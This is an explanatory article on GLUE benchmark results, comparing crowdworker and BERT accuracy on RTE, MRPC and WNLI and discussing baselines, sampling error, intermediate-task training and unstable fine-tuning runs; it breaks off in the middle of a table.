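Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, paid crowdworkers to take the GLUE tests because models were improving so fast that it was unclear how much room for improvement was left. The workers got 93.6% of the RTE examples and 95.9% of the WNLI examples right, while the larger BERT got 70.1% and 65.1%. On MRPC, the workers scored 80.8% and BERT scored 85.4%. RTE and WNLI were therefore hard for BERT but easy for people, while MRPC was hard for people too. Since then, models have improved a great deal on RTE and WNLI, and less on MRPC.

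### How the crowdworkers took the tests

Each worker began with 20 random examples from the task's development set, shown five to a page with a link to short instructions and a button that revealed the correct labels. Workers who got fewer than 65% right could not go on to the real test. The filter was loose because the software could not stop workers from revealing the labels and then correcting their answers.

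Nangia and Bowman then drew 500 random examples from each test set and had five different workers label each one. WNLI's test set is too small for this, so they used 145 examples, nearly all of it. The majority vote of the five workers counted as the human answer. MNLI has three labels, so about 2% of its examples ended in a tie, which they broke by choosing the label that was more frequent in the development set. The instructions described the tasks in everyday terms. For CoLA, the grammar task, they asked workers whether a sentence sounded as if a native English speaker had said it.

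Nangia and Bowman call their results a conservative estimate because the crowdworkers had only 20 practice examples. On CoLA, the crowdworkers scored 66.4, while an earlier panel of five linguistics PhD students scored 71.3 on a different sample, which gives some idea of how much training matters.

In one way, though, the method favours people, because it pools five opinions. If each worker is right with probability p, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority of five is right with probability

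p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)².

With p = 0.79 this comes to 0.93, about the human score on RTE. Workers' errors aren't independent, because a confusing example tends to confuse several of them, so a typical single worker's accuracy on RTE was probably between 79% and 94%. Even the bottom of that range is well above BERT's 70%.

### The gap, task by task

In 2019, the workers averaged 87.1 across all nine tasks and BERT averaged 80.5. The gaps on the individual tasks add up to about 59 points, and RTE and WNLI, which have the two smallest training sets, account for 54 of them. On the other seven tasks, BERT's leads on MRPC, QNLI and QQP (the Quora question pairs) nearly offset its deficits.

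These raw scores are hard to compare across tasks because the majority baselines differ. One way to adjust for this is to ask how much of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score a model has covered:

share of the distance = (score − baseline) / (100 − baseline).

A score of 85% is 70% of the way from a baseline of 50% to a perfect score, but only 53% of the way from a baseline of 68%. The table applies the formula to the six tasks that are scored by accuracy and have a known baseline.

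| Task | Majority baseline | People | BERT-large | Distance covered by people | Distance covered by BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 96% | 90% |
| QNLI | 50 | 91.2 | 92.7 | 82% | 85% |
| MNLI (first test set) | 33 | 92.0 | 86.7 | 88% | 80% |
| MRPC | 68 | 80.8 | 85.4 | 40% | 54% |
| RTE | 50 | 93.6 | 70.1 | 87% | 40% |
| WNLI | 65 | 95.9 | 65.1 | 88% | 0% |

MRPC's baseline is slightly uncertain. The GLUE paper gives 68% without specifying that it applies to the test set, and Dolan and Brockett's judges accepted 67% of the pairs in the whole corpus as paraphrases. Using 67% makes little difference, since BERT then covers 56% of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score and people cover 42%. QQP is left out because the published 63% does not reflect the mix of labels in its test set.

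BERT covered the smallest shares of the distance on RTE, MRPC and WNLI, so these tasks are still harder for it after the adjustment. Its result on MRPC looks much worse than the raw score suggests. The workers also covered only 40% of the distance on MRPC, the same share that BERT covered on RTE.

The formula assumes that a perfect score is possible, which may not be true if some of the labels are wrong. If the human score is the top of the scale instead, BERT covers 94% of the distance from the baseline to the top on SST-2, 46% on RTE and none on WNLI. On MRPC it exceeds the human score.

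BERT's zero on WNLI is probably fair, although a 65.1 on the leaderboard may show only that the entrant did not attempt the task. In the SuperGLUE paper, Wang and colleagues report that many entrants submitted the majority answer for every row. When Wang and colleagues trained BERT on SuperGLUE's version of the pronoun task, it scored 64.3, just below the majority-answer baseline.

### When all five workers agreed

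People may have done badly on MRPC because the instructions did not match the rule behind the labels, or because the pairs really are ambiguous. To separate these explanations, Nangia and Bowman looked at the examples on which all five workers gave the same answer. This removes both pairs that the instructions left unclear and pairs that are difficult in themselves. Nangia and Bowman expected unclear instructions to hurt only the people, since BERT had learned the rule from thousands of labelled pairs, but they expected pairs that are difficult in themselves to be hard for BERT as well.

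| Task | People, all examples | People, unanimous examples | BERT, all examples | BERT, unanimous examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 100.0 | 94.9 | 97.5 |
| MRPC | 80.8 | 90.2 | 85.4 | 88.9 |
| QQP | 80.4 | 89.4 | 89.3 | 92.5 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 97.4 | 70.1 | 73.0 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 97.5 | 65.1 | 59.3 |

On MRPC, excluding the pairs on which the workers disagreed raised their score by 9.4 points and BERT's by 3.5. Some of the workers' gain is automatic, since a majority is more likely to be wrong when the vote is split. But BERT's smaller gain suggests that many of these pairs were not especially difficult for a model that had seen the training set.

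If, for example, half of the MRPC pairs got a unanimous vote, the workers' accuracy on the other half would be about 71%, barely better than always answering "paraphrase", and BERT's would be about 82%. BERT could not do that well if the labels of those pairs were arbitrary, so they seem to follow a pattern that a model can learn from a few thousand examples but people do not pick up from 20. Consistent with this, BERT fell slightly below the workers on MRPC when Nangia and Bowman trained it on only 1,000 pairs.

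The results on QQP, GLUE's other paraphrase task, are similar. Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write short instructions that matched its labels, and they print 25 random pairs that show why. In two of the pairs, for example, one question is a narrower version of the other, but the labels differ. A question about preparing for a job interview is labeled a duplicate of one about preparing for a *first* job interview, while a question about which countries offer free education to Indian students is not labeled a duplicate of one about which *European* countries do.

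Vague instructions explain only part of the difficulty of MRPC. When all five workers agreed, they still contradicted the official label on about one pair in ten, compared with about one in forty on RTE and WNLI. Some of the contradicted MRPC labels are probably mistakes, like the label on the pair about Hartford share prices, which the judges chose without seeing the amounts. Others may reflect a different view of how much extra detail a paraphrase can contain. Dolan and Brockett's judges could not agree on a rule for that, so part of the difficulty is ambiguity that better instructions would not remove. Nangia and Bowman's data are not enough to determine how large that part is.

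On RTE, by contrast, BERT scored only 2.9 points higher on the examples where all five workers agreed, and it was still 24 points behind the workers, who had almost no training. Ambiguous examples therefore explain very little of its difficulty with RTE.

On WNLI, BERT's score fell from 65.1 to 59.3. A system that gives the same answer every time would show this drop if the workers agreed slightly less often on the "not entailment" examples.

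### How far RTE's own annotators agreed

The RTE labels are not perfectly clean either. Nangia and Bowman list the rates at which the annotators of the four editions in GLUE agreed with one another:

| Edition | Agreement |
|---|---|
| First | 80% |
| Second | 89.2% |
| Third | 87.8% |
| Fifth | 97.0% |

A second annotator agreed with the first on 80% of the pairs collected for the first challenge. Two people guessing at random between two equally common labels would agree half of the time, so 80% is only 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The released labels should be more reliable than that, because the organizers threw out the pairs on which the annotators disagreed. The 80% figure is a better guide to how often people disagree about what a typical reader would infer.

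The later rates are higher, but the annotators and the way they chose the pairs also changed between editions, so the increase may not mean that entailment became easier to judge.

Crowdworkers scored 93.6% on RTE, which is a reasonable estimate of the point above which a model's gains reflect only luck with doubtful labels. They scored 97.4% on the unanimous examples, which suggests that at most a few percent of the labels are wrong. BERT's error rate in 2018 was ten times that.

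### How much of a difference is chance

A test set is a sample, and a model's score would be slightly different on another sample of the same size. The usual measure of this is the standard error. For an accuracy p on n examples it is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

A model's true accuracy, meaning its score on a very large test set, would lie within two standard errors of its observed score about 95% of the time. A score of 90% on WNLI's 146 test examples has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the model's true accuracy could easily be 85% or 95%. The same score on RTE's 3,000 test pairs has a standard error of only 0.5 points.

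Many recent papers report scores on the development sets, which are much smaller than most of the test sets. *ElaLoRA* (2025), a paper on more efficient fine-tuning, lists 872 development examples for SST-2, 408 for MRPC and 276 for RTE, though published RTE scores fit 277 better (84.84%, for example, is 235 right out of 277). The table gives standard errors in percentage points at roughly the accuracy good models reach.

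| Task | Accuracy | Test set | Development set | Human sample, at the human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| MRPC | 85% | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| RTE | 85% | 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| WNLI | 90% | 2.5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |

The formula treats the examples as independent, but groups of WNLI rows share a premise. A model that misinterprets the premise may get the whole group wrong, so the uncertainty on WNLI is probably larger than the formula gives.

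BERT trails people on RTE by far too much for sampling error to explain. Its 4.6-point lead over people on MRPC is a little more than twice the combined standard error of the two scores, so the lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Chance matters most on WNLI, the pronoun task. In mid-2019 the best system scored 90.4%, or 132 rows out of 146, while the human workers got 139 out of 145. The SuperGLUE paper described this gap as relatively difficult to close, but it amounts to about eight rows, and chance could account for much of it. Estimates of human performance on the pronoun task also vary. Nangia and Bowman cite an earlier study in which crowdworkers averaged 92.1% on the public Winograd collection, and the SuperGLUE paper gives 100% for its own version of the test.

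### From 2018 to the middle of 2019

Scores on the official test sets exist for the first year or so of GLUE. The baselines in the first row are from the GLUE paper. The BigBird entry was a version of BERT trained on several sentence-pair tasks together (Google later gave the same name to an unrelated model). MRPC scores are accuracies.

| System | SST-2 | MRPC | RTE | WNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
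| Best GLUE baseline, 2018 | 90.4 | 78.0 | 58.9 | 65.1 |
| BERT-large, 2018 | 94.9 | 85.4 | 70.1 | 65.1 |
| BigBird, May 2019 | 95.6 | 88.2 | 85.1 | 65.1 |
| Best result by July 2019 | – | – | 86.3 | 90.4 |
| Crowdworkers | 97.8 | 80.8 | 93.6 | 95.9 |

The first row makes the RTE results of the time look better than they were. Wang and colleagues also trained six networks separately on each task, and these scored between 50.1% and 53.5% on RTE, barely better than chance. The same networks scored between 86% and 90% on SST-2. On WNLI, no baseline did better than always predicting the most common label, so they reported that score, 65.1, for every baseline.

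RTE scores then rose by almost 30 points in about a year, more than scores on any of the other three tasks except WNLI. WNLI scores jumped suddenly, but only in 2019, when researchers found a way to generate more pronoun examples for training. By July, the best overall GLUE score was above the crowdworkers' average, and the best system beat them on four of the nine tasks.

By this point, adjusting for guessing changes the ranking of the tasks. The scores of 86.3% on RTE and 90.4% on WNLI were each 73% of the way from the baseline to a perfect score. BigBird's 88.2% on MRPC was 63% of the way, and its 95.6% on SST-2 was 91%. Of RTE, WNLI and MRPC, MRPC had looked the easiest in 2018, but by this measure models were now furthest from perfect on it. It was also the only one of the three on which models had scored higher than people.

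Despite their higher scores on RTE, models still could not handle entailment in general. On GLUE's diagnostic set, where guessing scores 0 and a perfect system scores 1, the best baseline in 2018 scored 0.28. By mid-2019 the best systems had reached 0.42, while language researchers who labelled a sample of the set averaged 0.80. On some kinds of sentence, such as those with "or", the models did worse than chance.

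### Fine-tuned models in 2025 and 2026

Later scores are harder to compare with these because most researchers now report results on the development sets instead of using the GLUE site, and most leave out WNLI. *Predict and Reconstruct* (2026) uses the development sets because the test labels are not public. *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) describes omitting WNLI as standard practice and attributes this to the task's misleading development set.

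A development score is usually a little too high, because researchers also use the development set to choose their training settings. In *ModernELECTRA*, Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) tried 40 combinations of learning rate, batch size and training length for each task and reported the best. RTE has only 277 development examples, so the best of 40 scores will be partly due to luck. In their table, the smaller BERT scores 78.2% on RTE by the same method, while the larger BERT scored 70.1% on the test set in 2018. Longer training may explain part of that difference. On SST-2, which has a larger development set, the smaller BERT's score is still below the larger one's.

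The table below collects results from five papers published between November 2025 and November 2026. "Full fine-tuning" changes all of a model's weights. The other methods, often called adapters, train a small number of weights and leave most or all of the pretrained weights unchanged.

- The BERT and ModernBERT rows come from Shtopko and colleagues, who copied them from earlier work. ModernBERT is a redesign of BERT with far more pretraining text.
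- The rows for T5, a Google model that answers in words, come from Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Pyramid Tuning*.
- Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FourierMoE*, worked with RoBERTa-large, Facebook's retrained version of BERT.
- Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TuckA*, compared nine adapter settings on Microsoft's DeBERTa-v3-base, and the table gives the range.
- Belanec, Pecher and colleagues (2025), in *PEFT-Bench*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from Meta and reported F1 on all three tasks in the table.

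| Model and training | SST-2 | MRPC | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 93.1 | 89.5 | 78.2 |
| ModernBERT-base | 96.0 | 92.2 | 87.4 |
| T5-base, full fine-tuning | 92.5 | 90.2 | 75.4 |
| T5-base, best adapter | 94.5 | 90.7 | 82.0 |
| RoBERTa-large, full fine-tuning | 96.0 | 85.3 | 84.8 |
| RoBERTa-large, best adapter | 96.3 | 91.9 | 89.5 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base, nine adapter settings | 92.6–96.4 | 91.6–92.9 | 81.6–88.1 |
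| Llama 3 8B, LoRA adapter (F1) | 95.9 | 91.0 | 85.7 |

The MRPC column gives accuracy in some rows and the average of accuracy and F1 in others. The average is usually a few points higher, so MRPC looks easier in those rows. The two RoBERTa rows and the two T5 rows give accuracy.

The order of the raw scores has held since 2018. SST-2 is highest in every row of the table and RTE is lowest. Shtopko and colleagues list separate task scores for twelve models, from a 29-million-parameter BERT to ModernBERT, and RTE is the lowest of the tasks scored by accuracy for all twelve. The few exceptions include three of the thirteen RoBERTa runs that Jiang and colleagues compare, where RTE scores about a point or less above MRPC.

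After the adjustment for guessing, only SST-2's lead is secure. Whether MRPC or RTE is harder for a current fine-tuned model depends on the model and on how the scores are counted. T5-base with full fine-tuning covers 69% of the distance on MRPC and 51% on RTE, so RTE is harder for it. RoBERTa-large covers 54% on MRPC and 70% on RTE, so MRPC is harder for it. With the best adapter, RoBERTa-large covers 75% on MRPC and 79% on RTE, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

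With full fine-tuning, RoBERTa-large scores 85.3% on MRPC, almost exactly what BERT-large scored on the test set in 2018. Other models do better, but the gains on MRPC have been small compared with those on RTE, probably because there was less room to improve. Even when the human workers agreed unanimously, they matched only 90.2% of the labels, so a model that scores higher may be learning the habits of MRPC's particular judges. This is legitimate, since the same judges labeled the test set, but a further point on MRPC is then weak evidence that the model recognizes paraphrases better.

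People are most likely still more accurate on RTE than fine-tuned models the size of RoBERTa-large. The best adapter on RoBERTa-large got 248 of the 277 development pairs right, or 89.5%, while crowdworkers scored 93.6% on their sample of the test set. The gap is about two standard errors, and the adapter's development score is probably a little high. The adapter got 13 more pairs right than full fine-tuning did. Papers on adapters often print differences of one or two points on RTE in bold, but these amount to only about three to six pairs.

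Averages don't show these differences between tasks. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) reports a GLUE average of 91.0 for its best released model and 84.7 for BERT-base, across eight tasks excluding WNLI. The crowdworkers' average, calculated the same way, is about 87, so the best fine-tuned models now score well above them overall. Most of that lead comes from the two paraphrase tasks, where people are at a disadvantage, and from CoLA, where ordinary speakers score lower than linguists.

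Park and colleagues also found that the GLUE averages of two models trained on up to 8.8 trillion tokens (word pieces) levelled off after one or two trillion, although the models kept getting better at predicting hidden words. A larger model could still score higher, and one with 1.3 billion parameters reached 91.8. They attribute the plateau to BERT-style pretraining, because a model of the other common type, trained to predict the next word, kept improving on multiple-choice tests. But they did not run that comparison on GLUE, so doubtful labels in tasks like MRPC could also be holding the average down.

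The pronoun task has almost no comparable scores from these years. Belanec and colleagues included SuperGLUE's version, and its scores were by far the worst of their fifteen language-understanding tasks. Their Llama model with the LoRA adapter got an F1 of 53.6, and two other adapter methods got zero because the model gave the same answer every time. Even 53.6 is a poor result. F1 is not the share of correct answers, and a model that always answers "yes" would get about 52 if about a third of the pairs are positive, as in WNLI's test set. Belanec and colleagues had only about 500 training examples and used the same settings for all their tasks, so the same model might have done much better if trained differently.

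## Experiments that vary the training data

RTE has only 2,490 labelled training examples, MRPC 3,668 and WNLI 635, compared with 67,349 for SST-2 and 392,702 for MNLI. If small training sets make the three tasks hard, the other tasks should become about as hard when a model trains on equally few examples, and the three should become easier when the model also trains on similar data from elsewhere. With equally small training sets, BERT still does much worse on RTE and MRPC than on sentiment. Extra entailment data improves its score a lot on RTE, a little on MRPC and not measurably on WNLI. All of these results are noisy, because on training sets this small the same model, trained the same way, can score nearly 70% on RTE in one run and 50% in the next.

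### Equal numbers of examples

Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned the larger BERT on at most 5,000, 1,000 and 500 examples of each GLUE task and scored it on the official test sets. The last column of the table shows what share of the gap between the majority baseline and a perfect score BERT closes with 500 examples.

| Task | All examples | 5,000 | 1,000 | 500 | Distance covered with 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
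| SST-2 | 94.9 | 92.0 | 90.4 | 88.1 | 76% |
| QNLI | 92.7 | 89.2 | 86.6 | 85.7 | 71% |
| MNLI (first test set) | 86.7 | 76.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 | 43% |
| RTE | 70.1 | 69.2 | 65.6 | 61.5 | 23% |
| MRPC | 85.4 | 85.4 | 78.5 | 74.0 | 19% |
| WNLI | 65.1 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 0% |

After training on 500 film reviews from SST-2, BERT classifies 88% of new reviews correctly, but 500 entailment pairs from RTE bring it to only 61.5% on that task. With the full training sets, BERT covers 90% of the distance from chance to human accuracy on SST-2 and 40% on RTE, a gap of 50 points. With 500 examples of each, the gap is 53 points, so the difference in training set size does not explain why RTE is harder.

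MNLI is a fairer comparison for RTE, since it is also an entailment task. Nangia and Bowman find that people do about equally well on the two tasks, while BERT does 16 points worse on RTE, and they attribute this to the size of the training sets. With 500 training examples, BERT scores almost the same on both, 61.8 on MNLI and 61.5 on RTE. But MNLI has three labels, so guessing gets only a third of its examples right, compared with half on RTE, and 61.8% on MNLI is a much better result. Measured by how far BERT gets above chance, the gap between the tasks shrinks from 40 points with all the data to 20 points with 500 examples. By this measure, training set size accounts for about half of the difference between the two tasks. The other half may come from how the RTE pairs were put together, from several competitions and many kinds of application.

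With 500 training examples, BERT's F1 on MRPC is 80.7, which a model would also get by calling every pair a paraphrase. Its accuracy is 74.0%, still six points above the majority baseline, so it has learned a little. On QQP, the other paraphrase task, cutting the training set to 500 examples lowers BERT's accuracy from 89.3% to 75.4%, close to its accuracy on MRPC. Its high score on the full QQP depends on the 364,000 training examples.

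BERT's WNLI scores equal the majority baseline at every training set size, so these scores don't show how adding data affects performance. BERT beats the baseline on every other task with 500 examples, fewer than WNLI has, so a small training set alone can't explain why BERT learns nothing from WNLI.

The QNLI row is the least certain. Nangia and Bowman suggest that QNLI scores stay high with few training examples because the task's sentences come from Wikipedia, which BERT read in pretraining. Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, ran nearly the same experiment on the development sets and got 77.0% on QNLI with 1,000 examples, almost ten points below Nangia and Bowman's score. On SST-2 they got 91.1%, within a point of Nangia and Bowman's score.

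A weaker model has even more trouble with small training sets. In *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*, Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained the smaller BERT 20 times on 1,000 examples of each task and averaged the results. It reached 77.5% on SST-2, but only 54.7% on RTE and 38.7% on MNLI, both barely better than guessing. Its F1 on MRPC was 81.9, less than a point above the score for calling every pair a paraphrase.

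### Training on a related task first

Another 100,000 RTE examples would be hard to produce, but other entailment datasets already exist. Phang and colleagues tested whether these datasets could make up for the shortage, using a three-stage method called intermediate-task training.

1. The model goes through ordinary pretraining. Phang and colleagues used models that others had already pretrained.
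2. They fine-tune the model on a large labelled task, the intermediate task, going through its examples three times.
3. They discard the output layer from that task, add a new one with random weights, and fine-tune the model on the small target task in the usual way.

"Sentence Encoders on STILTs" tested four intermediate tasks. Three were existing datasets: MNLI, QQP and SNLI, which has 570,000 entailment pairs about image captions. The fourth was a new dataset of 600,000 sentences from books. Half of them had two to four pairs of words swapped, and the model had to tell the real sentences from the scrambled ones. BERT was pretrained on the same books, so it had already seen this kind of writing, though not this task.

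The table gives accuracy on the development sets for the larger BERT and for GPT, OpenAI's first pretrained model of that name.

| Intermediate task | SST-2, BERT | MRPC, BERT | RTE, BERT | MRPC, GPT | RTE, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 89.0 | 70.0 | 80.1 | 58.1 |
| MNLI | 93.2 | 89.5 | 83.4 | 87.3 | 67.9 |
| SNLI | 92.7 | 88.5 | 80.1 | 86.0 | 65.7 |
| QQP | 93.1 | 88.7 | 74.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
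| Scrambled sentences | 92.1 | 82.8 | 59.6 | 83.6 | 66.1 |

Training BERT on MNLI first raises its RTE score by 13 points, and training on SNLI first raises it by 10. QQP, a paraphrase dataset almost as large as MNLI, raises it by less than 5, and the scrambled sentences lower it by 10. This suggests that BERT needed entailment examples in particular, not just any large labelled dataset.

Vu and colleagues found the same pattern with the smaller BERT and a wider choice of intermediate tasks. The model scored 60.6% on RTE without an intermediate task. MNLI and SNLI each raised this to 77.6%, QNLI to 70.4%, and SciTail, an entailment task made from school science questions, to 69.3%. These are all the entailment tasks in their collection except RTE and WNLI. Of the other tasks, STS-B raised the score most, to 65.0%. QQP raised it to 61.7% with 364,000 training examples, while SciTail has only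 27,000, so the kind of example mattered more than the number.

BERT needs little RTE training data if it is trained on MNLI first. When Phang and colleagues repeated the experiment with only 1,000 RTE examples, BERT scored 82.7%, getting two fewer development pairs right than with all 2,490. Without MNLI it scored 69.0%.

The gain is somewhat smaller on the test set, where BERT went from 70.1% to 80.1%. Phang and colleagues picked their best models by development score, which makes the development scores a little too high. Wang and colleagues found a rise from 71.6% to 79.0% on SuperGLUE's copy of the task.

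On MRPC, by contrast, training on MNLI first raised BERT's accuracy by only half a point, or two sentence pairs out of 408, and training on QQP first lowered it slightly. QQP is a hundred times larger and its task is nearly the same, but its labels follow the habits of whoever marked duplicate questions on Quora, while MRPC's follow a few people's judgement of how much extra detail a paraphrase may contain. More MRPC data does help, as BERT's test accuracy rises by 11 points between 500 examples and the full training set. A larger set labelled by the same judges might well have raised it further, but no such set exists.

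GPT gained seven points on MRPC after intermediate training on MNLI. It had started nine points behind BERT and ended two behind, so most of the gain looks like catching up. Phang and colleagues suggest that this is because BERT's pretraining includes classifying pairs of passages, so its classification token is already partly trained to represent a pair. GPT has no such token and has to use the last word piece, which it has never used for classification. Almost any intermediate task would give it that training, which would explain why the scrambled sentences raised GPT's RTE score by eight points but lowered BERT's.

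### Entailment examples or general preparation

GPT's results raise the possibility that intermediate tasks help mostly by preparing a model for classification, whatever the tasks are about. Two studies of RoBERTa-large, a stronger model than BERT, provide evidence on this.

In *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*, Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa on every combination of 11 intermediate tasks and 10 target tasks, and averaged three runs of each. RoBERTa scored 83.5% on RTE without any intermediate task. The table shows how much some of the intermediate tasks changed that score.

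| Intermediate task | What the model does | Change on RTE |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos QA | Answers questions about blog posts that need common sense | +5.1 |
| HellaSwag | Picks the likeliest continuation of a story | +4.8 |
| SciTail | Judges entailment in school science | +3.4 |
| MNLI | Judges entailment in many kinds of text | +3.1 |
| SST-2 | Judges the sentiment of film reviews | +2.6 |
| QQP | Matches questions with the same meaning | −2.4 |
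| CCG | Tags each word with its grammatical role | −18.2 |

Pruksachatkun and colleagues conclude that tasks requiring complex reasoning and inference tend to help most. The sentiment task does not fit this pattern well, since it requires neither but helped nearly as much as MNLI.

Chang and Lu (2021), in *Rethinking Why Intermediate-Task Fine-Tuning Works*, went further and removed the reasoning from HellaSwag, one of the best intermediate tasks. In HellaSwag, a person wrote the correct continuation of each story and a program generated the three wrong ones. Chang and Lu deleted the beginnings of the stories, so RoBERTa could learn only to recognize machine-written text from the four endings. They also built a similar task from Wikipedia sentences, with false endings written by GPT-2. They trained 36 models for each combination of intermediate and target task, varying the learning rate,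 the batch size and other settings. Both tasks worked about as well as the original HellaSwag on RTE and every other target. Training on as few as 2,000 examples of HellaSwag without the beginnings gave a noticeable gain.

Not every simple task helped. Chang and Lu also tried a version of HellaSwag with shuffled words in the false endings, and it often hurt performance. This is consistent with the effect of the scrambled sentences on BERT.

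Their explanation is close to the one Phang and colleagues gave for GPT. RoBERTa's pretraining consists only of predicting hidden words, so its classification token is not trained to sum up the meaning of a text, and an intermediate task can provide that training. Neither study repeats the comparison with BERT, whose token gets some training during pretraining. BERT's gains on RTE were three or four times as large as RoBERTa's and depended much more on the intermediate task being about entailment. The two accounts could both be right if general preparation adds a few points for most models and entailment examples add ten or more for BERT.

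BERT scores 83.4% on RTE after intermediate training on 392,702 MNLI examples. RoBERTa scores 83.5% with the 2,490 RTE examples and no intermediate task, mainly because it was pretrained for longer on much more text. So the RTE training set is too small for BERT, but a better-pretrained model can learn much more from it.

### WNLI after training on other tasks

Phang and colleagues report the same WNLI scores for every model and intermediate task, 56.3% on the development set and 65.1% on the test set. These scores come from assigning the most frequent label to every example, as Devlin and colleagues had done, because the models generally did no better than chance on WNLI.

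Vu and colleagues trained the smaller BERT on WNLI, GLUE's pronoun task. It scored 52.1% on the development set after one pass through the training examples, 46.5% after two and 45.1% after three. Always choosing the most common label would score 56.3%. Training on MNLI first gave 40.8%, and training on SNLI first gave 39.4%.

The model that had trained on MNLI got only three fewer of the 71 rows in WNLI's development set right, and memorization could explain the drop. A model that memorizes WNLI's training set does worse on the development set, so its score would fall with every pass over the training data, as it did here. The result therefore doesn't show that MNLI makes pronouns harder.

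SuperGLUE's version of the pronoun task shares no sentences between its sets, so its results are easier to interpret. Pruksachatkun and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large scored 67.3% on it and that training on MNLI first added 0.3 points. The development set has 104 examples and they ran each experiment three times, so the gain is one more correct answer across all three runs. The most helpful intermediate task, a set of questions about who did what to whom, added 4.8 points, or five more correct answers per run.

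Training on MNLI does not help with pronouns, but few of its pairs depend on choosing between two nouns, so more pronoun examples might still help. Chang and Lu found some evidence that they would. They trained RoBERTa on different amounts of WinoGrande, a much larger collection of Winograd-style puzzles. With 160 puzzles, it learned almost nothing, and the loss stayed about constant throughout training. As the number of puzzles grew into the thousands, its best runs benefited less and less from training on another task first, as expected if the puzzles were teaching it what it needed.

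### Runs that differ only by chance

Phang and colleagues trained BERT 20 times on each of the small tasks and reported the run with the best development score. Their RTE score without an intermediate task is 70.0% (194 of the 277 development pairs) in the table for the full training sets and 74.0% (205 pairs) in the table for at most 5,000 examples. RTE has only 2,490 training examples, so both experiments apparently used all of them, yet the best of 20 runs still differed by four points.

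If BERT's baseline on RTE is 74.0%, training on MNLI adds 9 points instead of 13, which is still a large gain. On MRPC, the same two tables give BERT baselines of 89.0% and 87.3%, a difference of seven pairs, so MNLI's apparent gain of two pairs there is too small to be evidence of an improvement.

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, measured how much results depend on the random seed, the number that sets a program's sequence of random choices. They fine-tuned the larger BERT 2,100 times, changing only the seeds within each task. One seed controlled the starting weights of the new output layer, which make up 0.0006% of the network, and another controlled the order of the training examples. For RTE, MRPC and CoLA they combined 25 seeds of each kind, for 625 runs per task. For SST-2 they ran 225.

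| Task | Standard deviation between runs | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.3 | 95.1 |
| MRPC (average of accuracy and F1) | 6.1 | 91.4 |
| RTE | 6.9 | 77.3 |
| CoLA (Matthews correlation × 100) | 10.1 | 67.6 |

Scores on RTE vary about 25 times as much as scores on SST-2. The best RTE run scored seven points above the 70.0% that Phang and colleagues had reported for the same model. On MRPC, the best BERT run beat the published scores of two newer models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, both at 90.9. Reporting only this run could make BERT look like the better model, although some of its advantage is luck with the development set.

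The scores on RTE and MRPC form two groups, one of models that learned the task and one of models that did about as well as the majority baseline. Some seeds landed in the lower group much more often than others. One set of starting weights gave the best average on both CoLA and RTE, the second best on MRPC and the third best on SST-2, and Dodge and colleagues do not know why. Bad runs are usually recognizable early, so they recommend starting many runs and stopping the weakest ones. For example, with enough computing time for 20 full runs on MRPC, the best plan was to start 41 and continue 11 of them after 30% of the training.

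### Why some runs learn nothing

Two groups studied failed fine-tuning runs in 2020 and reached nearly the same diagnosis. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, call a run failed if its final accuracy is no better than the majority baseline. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, ran the usual recipe 50 times on RTE, and 48% of the runs ended below 55% accuracy.

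A failed model does badly on its training examples too. Its training loss stays close to 0.69, or −ln(1/2), the loss of a model that always gives each of the two labels a probability of one half. So the model has failed to learn from the small training set at all, rather than memorizing it and doing badly on new examples.

Mosbach and colleagues traced the failed runs to the gradients, the numbers the training program uses to change each weight. In a successful run on RTE, the gradients are small for about 70 updates and then grow. In a failed run, they stay large only in the top layers and almost vanish in the lower ones, so the top layers change a great deal while most of the network stops changing. The changes in the top layers damage the model's ability to predict hidden words. Earlier researchers had suspected that this forgetting caused the failures, but Mosbach and colleagues think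 it is a result of them. When they put the pretrained weights back into about 10 of the 24 layers, the ability returned.

Both groups blame a missing step in the training program. Most researchers fine-tune BERT with Adam, a method that keeps a running average of recent gradients, m, and another of their squares, v. At update number t, with gradient g, it computes

m = 0.9 × (previous m) + 0.1 × g

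v = 0.999 × (previous v) + 0.001 × g²

and changes the weight by the learning rate times m/√v. Both averages start at zero, so they are too low at first, and v takes much longer to recover than m. Dividing by a number that is too small makes the change too large. The original Adam corrects for this by multiplying the learning rate by

√(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ).

Devlin and colleagues left this correction out of the program they released with BERT, and the omission carried over to other widely used programs. Hugging Face's library restored the correction by default in July 2019.

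Without the correction, the first update is about three times too large, and the tenth is six and a half times too large. The excess then fades slowly. On MNLI it is gone after the first few thousand of the 36,800 updates, but the last update is still 2.2 times too large on RTE, which has only 234 updates, 1.9 times on MRPC and 4.1 times on WNLI. BERT's recipe raises the learning rate gradually from zero, but only over the first tenth of training. On RTE that is 23 updates, and when they end, the steps are still six times the intended size.

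Mosbach and colleagues recommend restoring the Adam optimizer's bias correction and training on small datasets for 20 epochs instead of three. They compared this with the usual recipe over 25 random seeds.

| Task and metric | Usual recipe, mean ± standard deviation | Usual recipe, best run | Their recipe, mean ± standard deviation | Their recipe, best run |
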